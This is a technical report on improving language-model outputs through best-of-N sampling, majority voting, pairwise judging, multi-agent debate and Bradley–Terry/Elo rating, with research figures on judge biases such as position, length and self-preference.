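# Pairwise Ranking and Multi-Agent Debate as Ways to Improve Model Outputs

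## Making several answers, then choosing or revising

Pairwise ranking and multi-agent debate are ways to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. Both use extra computation when the model answers. In pairwise ranking, a model produces several answers to a task, and a judge, often the same model with a different prompt, compares them two at a time to rank them. In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer, read each other's answers, and then argue or revise. Some systems combine the two methods in a loop, using the highest-ranked answers to produce the next batch.

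All of these methods rely on a language model rarely giving exactly the same answer twice. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Ten runs on the same question can therefore produce ten different answers, some right and some wrong. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 97% of the time, but the system still has to identify which attempt is correct.

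Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how often a model produced a correct answer separately from how often a selection method picked one. They drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. Over that range, the largest improvement among the methods for picking a single answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On a set of real software bugs, a stronger model fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, because each project's own tests could identify working fixes. Such tests are an outside check, meaning their results do not depend on any model's opinion, but most questions do not come with one.

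Newer models have the same gap. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, a chooser that always picked a successful attempt out of five, when there was one, could add 13.0 percentage points to the single-try score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 to that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*.

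### Best-of-N and majority vote

A candidate is one of several outputs for the same task. The generator is the model that produces or revises candidates, and the judge is the model or person that decides which of two candidates is better. This decision is a pairwise comparison, as opposed to a score for a single candidate.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a judge. The generator produces N candidates, and the system returns the one that a judge or scoring model rates highest. If the generator is right with probability *p* and the judge is perfect, the method fails only when all N candidates are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)^N.

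Real judges make mistakes, and a larger pool of answers also gives them more chances to err, because it contains more wrong answers that happen to look good. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a crude score, the average probability that the model had assigned to its own tokens. Choosing by that score lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.56% with a single answer to 65.83% with 80. Judges can also fail to return a usable choice. In a programming test in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), GLM-5 had a correct program available on 88 tasks but submitted one on only 55. It returned no usable choice in 27 of the 33 losses and chose a wrong program in the other six. In a separate test of 60 tasks, another model choosing among its own candidates had a correct answer available on 54 and submitted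 a correct one on 52 of them.

Majority vote doesn't need a judge. The system samples several answers independently and returns the most common one, which researchers also call self-consistency. Hariri and colleagues point out that "plurality" would be more accurate than "majority", because the winning answer needs more votes than any other answer but doesn't need more than half.

Voting has two requirements. The answers must be of a kind that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters but not essays, and the correct answer must be more common than any single wrong one. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. Either answer can win in a small sample, but as the sample grows, the observed shares approach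 the true ones and the wrong answer becomes more likely to win. By a normal approximation, the right answer wins the vote about 37% of the time with 1,000 samples, about 15% with 10,000, and less than 0.1% with 100,000. Yet there is a more than 99% chance that the right answer appears at least once in just ten samples.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*. If the right answer to a question is more probable than the most common wrong one, the question is "easy" and enough votes will get it right. If the wrong answer is more probable, the question is "hard" and enough votes will get it wrong. A benchmark usually mixes both kinds, so total accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall, as they observed with GPT-3.5 on several sets of questions.

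The gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often a vote selects it depends on the model and the questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems by a very small older model. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote selected a correct answer on only 45% and stopped improving after about 64 samples. On more than half of the problems that the vote got right, fewer than half of the attempts were correct, but the correct answer still won because the errors were scattered over many different answers. A stronger model in the study by Hariri and colleagues had a correct answer among 80 attempts on 91.67% of competition questions, and the vote selected it on 78.33%. The gap was smaller for this model, but voting improved accuracy by less than three percentage points over a single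 attempt.

### The loop

Voting and best-of-N both stop once they have chosen. A fuller procedure uses the comparisons to produce new candidates:

1. The generator produces several candidates for the task.
2. The judge compares candidates in pairs.
3. The system turns the results of those comparisons into a ranking.
4. The generator revises the leading candidates, combines them, or writes new ones in the light of what won and lost.
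5. The new candidates re-enter the pool at step 2, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) present in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, uses this approach to propose research hypotheses. It divides the steps among separate agents, each a Gemini model with its own instructions. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them, a third ranks them in a tournament, and a fourth rewrites them. The system then passes lessons from the tournament to the other agents.

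Many systems use only part of the cycle. The tournaments of Chen, Pan and colleagues end at step 3 and return the winner. In debate among peers, models read each other's answers and revise their own without ranking them, so the process goes more or less straight from step 1 to step 4.

A system that generates several answers can use judgements of them in three ways. It can choose the final answer, or decide which candidates to work on further and which to drop. It can also guide the generator's revisions by including the judge's reasons or favoured candidates in the next round's prompt.

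Buvanesh and colleagues draw a similar distinction between selecting among finished solutions, searching over partial ones, and combining old solutions into new ones. They point out that a wrong judgement at the end affects only one answer, while one made partway through can remove a promising start or keep a bad one, and everything the generator writes afterwards builds on that error. Better judging should therefore help in all three cases, and in their experiments it did. Having models score small random groups of candidates together raised accuracy over earlier methods by up to 7 percentage points in selection and up to 10 in search. When models combined old solutions into new ones, the gain on coding tasks was 11 points.

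### Whether judging is easier than producing

The loop makes sense only if the judge can recognise quality that the generator cannot reliably produce. If the two abilities were always equal, a model's opinion of its own answers would add little to the answers themselves. There are decent reasons to expect a difference. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort them into three kinds:

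- A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition, as when a person cannot bring a name to mind but knows it on a list.
- A computational gap exists where a solution takes long to find and little time to check, as with a completed sudoku.
- An aesthetic gap is the ability to see that a piece of writing is good without being able to write it.

The aesthetic kind is the hardest to study, because no answer key exists.

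For facts, the gap between producing an answer and checking one can be considerable. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort was right half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither, leaving the dispute unresolved.

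In the same experiments, after the researchers trained smaller models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. A judge with this weakness can accept an outdated answer even though the generator would no longer write it.

Evidence from mathematics is encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems at the frontier of what models can do, three generators checked their own solutions step by step. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. However, a judge that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the generator's steps were correct, so only the excess over that rate is evidence of real checking.

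*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the gain from a judge, which is the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share of correct answers that the generator produces unaided. If a generator is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, gains were consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a judge of a different model family. More accurate solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written, so greater skill at solving did not improve self-checking. These results matter in practice because using one model as both generator and judge is the cheapest way to build a loop. The judges in the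 study looked at one answer at a time, so its figures do not transfer directly to pairwise comparison.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to answer better did not improve its ability to check answers to the same degree, even on the same task. Training a model to check answers carried over better to producing them. A small model trained only to check its own solutions scored 65.6% on a set of mathematics problems, 6.0 points above a copy trained only to produce solutions. The idea that models judge answers better than they produce them is therefore an assumption for builders to test on their own task, with the judge they intend to use.

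Comparing two candidates may be easier than scoring one. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) use the analogy of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is clearer instead of asking for their prescription. Two solutions can each sound plausible alone, but reading them side by side draws attention to the step where they diverge. However, model judges have biases in such comparisons, for instance towards whichever candidate comes first.

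### Two purposes of debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different aims. In peer debate, several models answer, read one another's answers and revise, usually for a fixed number of rounds. The aim is a better answer, and the natural test is whether the group beats a single model or a simple vote with the same amount of compute. In judged debate, debaters argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides between them. The aim is to help an overseer, who may know less than the debaters, reach the right verdict.

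Results for peer debate do not carry over to judged debate, or vice versa. A model that keeps defending a wrong answer hinders peer debate, but in judged debate one side is often assigned to defend a wrong answer, and the procedure works if the judge recognizes that it is wrong. Peer debate can also produce a correct consensus without making the answer any easier for an outside reader to check.

The parts of these systems have separate origins. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best-known model for ranking items from paired comparisons. The Elo rating, which rises or falls with each game, comes from chess and is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate before a judge in *AI Safety via Debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems. Debate among peers became common after 2023,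 when Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a language model answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's replies.

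## How a model judge compares two outputs

### One comparison, step by step

A pairwise comparison usually takes one call to a language model. The prompt contains the task, the two candidates under neutral labels such as A and B, the criteria, and the required format for the verdict. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a typical prompt to test whether responses followed formatting instructions. The judge had to check each response against every instruction, one at a time, and then write A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets so that a program could find the verdict. The prompt also included a warning not to let the order or length of the responses affect the decision, but the warning did not work very well.

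The simplest way to read the verdict is to look for the letter in the judge's reply. Tripathi and colleagues instead recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens A, B and C, which also show how close the decision was. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the judge rate both candidates from 1 to 10 in the same reply. The higher rating wins, and the gap roughly measures confidence, so 9 against 3 counts for more than 6 against 5. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) asked for a short reason in favour of each candidate as well as a verdict, and later used those reasons to revise the candidates.

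Many prompts let the judge abstain. Guan and Du include a "no preference" option because both candidates may be right, or both wrong, and a forced choice would then add noise. Many prompts also ask for an analysis before the verdict so that the verdict can draw on it.

The criteria need some care, because judges that see the same qualities in two responses can still weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, those that chose different overall winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the other plan more insightful.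 A prompt that asks only which response is better leaves that trade-off to the judge. But judges that chose different winners agreed much less often on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64%) and the correctness of the final answer (66%).

### Comparing two candidates or scoring one

Scoring candidates one at a time takes less compute than comparing every pair. Sixteen candidates require 16 scores or 120 comparisons, and each comparison prompt contains two candidates.

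The main argument for comparing two outputs is that the judge doesn't need a scale. A judge that scores a single solution has to decide what 7 out of 10 means without another solution to compare it with, and Singh and colleagues found that such scores were often too high for plausible but wrong solutions.

Guan and Du give an example from a mathematics competition. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution fixes the position of the 7 and gives eight as the answer. The other multiplies the same eight arrangements by the seven positions the 7 could occupy, which gives the correct answer, 56. The first solution reads well alone because its only error is the missing factor, but the omission is easy to see next to the other solution. Four of five verifiers preferred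 the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, found no difference.

Several experiments support this argument. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 500 pairs, and pairwise judging was right 86% of the time, compared with 59% for single scoring. Singh and colleagues used the same 1–10 scale for both methods, and comparison improved the accuracy of the selected answers by up to 10% on programming and mathematics tasks. Guan and Du gave the same set of verifiers either one candidate to approve or two to compare. In a task that required completing legal chess moves, comparison raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62% to 70% but used up to about four times as many input tokens.

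The argument against pairwise judging is that it draws attention to every difference, including those that do not matter. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reported that model judges preferred wordy and authoritative text more strongly when comparing two responses than when scoring each response alone. To measure the effect, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the response that a judge had rejected in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. The pairwise verdict then flipped in about 35% of cases, while the preference implied by single scores flipped in only 9%. In a separate test, both responses followed all the instructions, so a tie was the right verdict. Single scores tied in 85–93% of these cases, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%.

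Tripathi and colleagues tested open models from 2024 as judges, so the sizes of these effects may be different for newer models. The 9% figure may also make single scoring look slightly better than it is, because a coarse score that rarely changes also makes it harder to tell two good answers apart.

Single scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to prefer scores at particular positions in the list of options, with some favouring the first and others the last. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that judges are easier to fool with text written to attack them when they give single scores.

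Whether a judge should score outputs separately or compare them directly depends on the task. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) tested models trained either to score options separately or to consider them together. Separate scoring was more accurate on one set of selection tasks (62.6% against 41.6%), partly because the joint method was sensitive to the position of the options. The joint method did better on yes-or-no questions about calling software functions (75.9% against 60.9%). For the loops this report covers, comparison looks most useful when one candidate contains a definite error that the other avoids. When two candidates are about equally good, style is more likely to decide the result. Jeong and colleagues had the judge analyse each candidate separately before comparing them, which reduced the bias and beat separate scoring on a standard benchmark.

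### Position in the prompt

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate for its place in the prompt, regardless of its content. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off for several. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first slot half the time. The judges' rates differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

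An average like this can hide a lot of inconsistency, because a preference for the first slot on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with length held roughly equal and no ties allowed. In one layout, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. Overall, it chose the first slot about 49.5% of the time, but swapping the order reversed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Across all judges and layouts, verdicts reversed on 24% to 53% of pairs.

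The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the second both times on 26% and the first on 7%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

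Position bias also depends on the task, so a low bias on one task is weak evidence of a low bias on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, which used open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that, on a set of summaries, the same model chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one pair.

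Noise alone cannot explain all of these reversals. Suppose a judge prefers one candidate with probability *q* each time, regardless of order. If asked twice independently, it picks different winners with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs across a panel of four older open models, and on 78.8% for the judge from the Gemma family. Both rates exceed one half, so the order must have determined some of the verdicts.

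#### Asking in both orders

The standard correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the candidates in opposite orders, and keep the verdict only if the same candidate wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, the system records a tie or picks a winner at random.

A hypothetical judge compares 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate. In 70 pairs, it picks the correct candidate in either order. In 20, it cannot distinguish the two and picks whichever comes first. In the other 10, the incorrect candidate is longer and more confidently worded, and the judge picks it in either order.

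| Pairs | Correct candidate first | Correct candidate second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 recognised | right | right | right |
| 20 undecided | right | wrong | tie or random draw |
| 10 misled by style | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 90 | 70 | 70, or about 80 with random draws |

If the judge sees each pair in only one order, its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on the positions of the correct candidates. Asking in both orders removes that dependence and identifies the 20 unreliable verdicts. Of the remaining 80, 87.5% are right. The judge is still wrong on the 10 pairs in which style misled it, and those verdicts now look more reliable because they were the same in both orders.

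If the system only needs a winner, asking a single question with the order chosen at random would also give about 80 correct choices on average, with half as many questions. Zhou and colleagues' system does this. The second question is worth asking when the system can act on knowing that a pair is undecided, for example by asking a better judge.

The correction also discards evidence. Awuni and colleagues point out that a judge may have a real but slight preference even when it reverses its verdict on a pair, and recording a tie loses that preference. When the judge reverses on more than half the pairs, as in their panel, the loss is considerable.

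Zarei and colleagues tested whether a tie option and a written analysis could prevent the conflicts. Adding only a tie option to a plain question about overall quality increased conflicts in six of eight settings. Pairs that the judge called equal in only one order also counted as conflicts. With the articles placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1's conflict rate rose from 53% to 70%, even though it almost never used the option. The researchers then had the judges consider four criteria separately. In that format, a tie option together with a written analysis reduced conflicts by 44–65% compared with using neither. Much of the reduction came from abstention, as the judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51–67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9–29%.

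### Length and confident style

Length is harder to correct for than position, because changing a candidate's length means rewriting it. Measurements of its influence also disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, though they warn that they used a single prompt and a single measure. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and winners were on average about 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After a program made the generators rewrite their summaries to a common length, the slightly longer one won 57%.

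In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from physicians. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete, and the same may be true of the summaries before their lengths were equalised. The rewriting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues is better evidence of error, because they added style to a fixed response. Assertive phrasing alone flipped 26–43% of the pairwise verdicts, depending on the judge.

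### The judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. Counting how often a judge chooses its own answer does not measure this tendency. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that competes against much weaker ones should choose its own answers nearly every time.

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the rank that each model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this effect, since the names were already hidden from the judges. Revealing them reduced the gap slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions.

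On average, each of the eight models ranked its own answer above 65% of the competing ones. If all eight had judged their own answers correctly, that average would be 50%, since each win for one answer is a loss for another. So at least some of the models overrated their own answers. The other judges' rankings can't establish which answers were better, and a review by physicians was still incomplete.

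Judges' preference for their own output extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues ran pairwise comparisons in which judges saw answers from a smaller model of their own family but never their own output. A candidate received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the other judges. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, using one model to generate and judge all the candidates would not remove the bias, because the judge might still favour the most predictable one.

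On tasks with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of judges' preference for their own answers was justified, because stronger models did write better answers. This self-preference was harmful mainly when the judge would have failed the task itself, which is also when a good judge is most needed. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the harm.

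### Preferences that go in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are non-transitive, so no ranking can agree with all three. If a judge picked each winner by coin toss, a quarter of all triples of outputs would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular.

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that non-transitivity generally increased as the models being compared came closer in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less transitive throughout. More recent judges do better. Guan and Du found that 89–98% of triples were transitive with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zarei and colleagues counted only triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the candidates was reversed, and at most 1.7% of those were circular. Only 117 to 365 of 800 triples passed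 that test, so position bias was a much bigger obstacle to a ranking than cycles. Cycles also affect ratings calculated from comparisons, but a judge that produces no cycles isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always chose the longer candidate would be perfectly transitive.

### Accuracy on pairs with a known answer

Comparison accuracy is the probability that the judge prefers the correct candidate when only one of the two is correct. JudgeBench measures something close to this, using pairs from areas such as mathematics and programming that are labeled for objective correctness. MT-Bench uses human preferences as labels instead. The results below come from Norman and colleagues.

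| Judge | Agreement with human preferences, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The judges agree with human preferences at similar rates, but their accuracy at identifying the correct output ranges from not far above chance to nearly perfect. Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences about as well as the best judges did, but it was wrong on a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

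Accuracy also depends on the pairs being compared. In the experiments by Guan and Du, a vote of five GPT-5-mini verifiers chose the correct candidate in 88% of pairs on the chess task and in 78% on a set of very hard academic questions. A judge's accuracy on one benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy on another task.

### Random and systematic error

Two judges with the same comparison accuracy can differ in how much they benefit from repeated questioning. Suppose one judge has a 70% chance of being right each time, on every pair, and its mistakes are independent. If a system asks it about each pair five times and takes the majority verdict, accuracy rises to about 84%, and asking more times raises it further. If another judge is always right on 70% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 70% however many times the system asks.

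The first judge's errors are random and the second's are systematic. A blind spot is a class of cases in which a judge is systematically wrong. Real judges make both kinds of error. When a judge is wrong more often than right on a pair, repeating the comparison makes the result worse, because the majority settles on the wrong candidate.

High repeatability can therefore be misleading, because a judge can repeat a wrong verdict consistently. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself when asked the same questions again, although it had the largest position bias of all 21 judges. They had set the randomness of the model's output to its minimum, so high agreement was expected.

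Guan and Du ran tournaments in which the judge was asked a general question about which solution was better. Asking it five times per match instead of once raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the tasks with right answers. Asking five questions about different aspects of the solutions helped much more.

Swapping the order of two candidates exposes position bias because nothing else changes. Length and authorship can't be varied this way because each candidate's length and author are fixed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's verdicts alone cannot separate biases related to length or authorship from real differences in quality. If a judge usually prefers longer answers, its verdicts are equally consistent with the judge being biased towards length and with the longer answers being better. A statistical correction for length therefore depends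 on an assumption about how much of the preference is deserved, unless the system has evidence of quality from outside the judge.

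## Turning comparisons into ratings

After a batch of comparisons, the system has to turn the wins and losses into a ranking. Counting wins is enough when every pair of candidates has met the same number of times. In most loops, however, some candidates have had more comparisons or faced stronger opponents, and beating three strong candidates is better evidence of quality than beating three weak ones. Rating methods account for this by estimating each candidate's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents.

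### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

In the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate with twice its opponent's strength wins two matches in three. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, more than two decades before Bradley and Terry.

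The formula predicts results from strengths, so ranking the candidates means working backwards to estimate their strengths from the results. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. For any set of strengths, this probability is found by multiplying together the probabilities the formula gives to the winner of each match. At the best fit, each candidate's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts against the opponents it met.

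Suppose a judge compares three candidates several times:

| Pair | Result | Prediction if A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2–1 | A wins 2/3 of matches |
| B against C | 2–1 | B wins 2/3 of matches |
| A against C | 4–1 | A wins 4/5 of matches |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit this table exactly. So do 8, 4 and 2, because only the ratios matter. Newman fixes the scale by setting the geometric mean to 1, which gives 2, 1 and 0.5. Each strength is then the candidate's odds of beating an average opponent. The model also gives odds for pairs that never met. Without the A–C matches, A's odds of beating C would still be 4 to 1, which is A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C.

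Real tables seldom fit exactly, so a program improves the strengths step by step. In Zermelo's procedure, each candidate's new strength is its number of wins divided by the sum of 1/(own strength + opponent's strength) over its matches. The program repeats this until the strengths stop changing. Newman's variant reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used Zermelo's procedure to rank research proposals, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Counting a judge's probabilities as fractions of a win gave more accurate estimates in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

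Maximum likelihood fails when a candidate has won every match, because no finite strength is high enough. Finite strengths exist only if a chain of wins leads from every candidate to every other. Results from small pools often don't meet this condition, and results from a judge that never contradicts itself never do, even though they put the candidates in a clear order. Newman solves this with a prior, an assumption about the strengths before any match. It has the same effect as giving each candidate one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. If A has beaten B once and there are no other results, the fit with this prior gives A a 74% chance of winning a rematch, instead of 100%.

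### Elo ratings

Elo does not wait for a full table. It updates two ratings after every match, beginning with the expected score of candidate A, whose rating is R_A, against candidate B, whose rating is R_B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If draws are impossible, this is A's chance of winning. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. After the match, A's new rating is:

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

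S_A is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and 0.5 for a draw, and K is the size of the update step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual values of K in chess as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

In Google's Co-Scientist, each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Suppose two new hypotheses are compared and K is 32. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. If the winner then faces another new hypothesis, its expected score is about 0.52, so a win would add only about 15 points, raising it to 1231, and a loss would subtract about 17.

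Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for the chance of a win. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength, plus a constant. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this conversion, with ratings centred on 1500. On that scale, the three candidates in the table above would be rated about 1620, 1500 and 1380.

Elo and a batch fit estimate the ratings differently. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) describes the Elo update as a step of gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a model a little at a time. After each match, Elo moves the ratings one step in the direction that makes the result more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. K sets the size of the step, and Elo never uses that match again. A batch fit keeps all the matches and adjusts the ratings until no change would make the whole set of results more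 probable.

### The same matches in another order

Because Elo handles matches one at a time, their order affects the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1200 and each win one match against the other. If A wins first, the ratings become 1216 and 1184. B then gains about 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated opponent, so B finishes at about 1201.5 and A at 1198.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the two candidates equal strength in either order.

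Longer runs of wins have a larger effect on the ratings. If A wins the first ten matches and B wins the next ten, they have the same record, but B finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies that B would win 68% of future matches.

Giving more weight to recent games can be useful in chess, where players improve and decline, but a candidate is a fixed piece of text, so its latest match is no better evidence than its first. A smaller K reduces the effect of match order, but the ratings then take longer to separate good candidates from bad ones. Another remedy is to replay the stored matches in many random orders and average the final ratings.

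### What a rating measures

A rating predicts how often a particular judge would prefer one candidate to others in the same pool. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every candidate would change no prediction. A rating of 1300 in one tournament is therefore not necessarily better than 1250 in another. Elo also cannot show that a whole pool has improved. If all candidates enter at 1200 and every match uses the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and the average stays at 1200 however good the candidates become.

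Ratings also include the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and further matches only measure those biases more precisely.

#### Few matches, wide uncertainty

Ratings based on few matches are very uncertain. If A beats B in six of ten independent matches, the best estimate of the gap is 70 points in A's favour, but an approximate 95% interval runs from 150 points in B's favour to 290 in A's. With 600 wins in 1,000 matches, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 48 to 92 points in A's favour. Asking about the same pair again and getting the same verdict does not add an independent match.

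The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty in ratings. A program draws matches at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes doing this 1,000 times and taking the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the matches come from many tasks, a program can redraw whole tasks instead, as *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) does, so that the range reflects how much the ratings depend on the choice of tasks.

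Even a large number of matches may leave the top places in doubt. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, under a Bradley–Terry fit, on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. With a language model as judge, it took nine of 49,938 verdicts, and in another data set it took 92 of 3,355. The search was for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would be very unlikely to change the leader, but the result shows how close the first two models were. Intervals for ranks can also be too narrow. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives stricter intervals for 45 models on the same site, which matched the published ones for about half of the models and were wider for the others.

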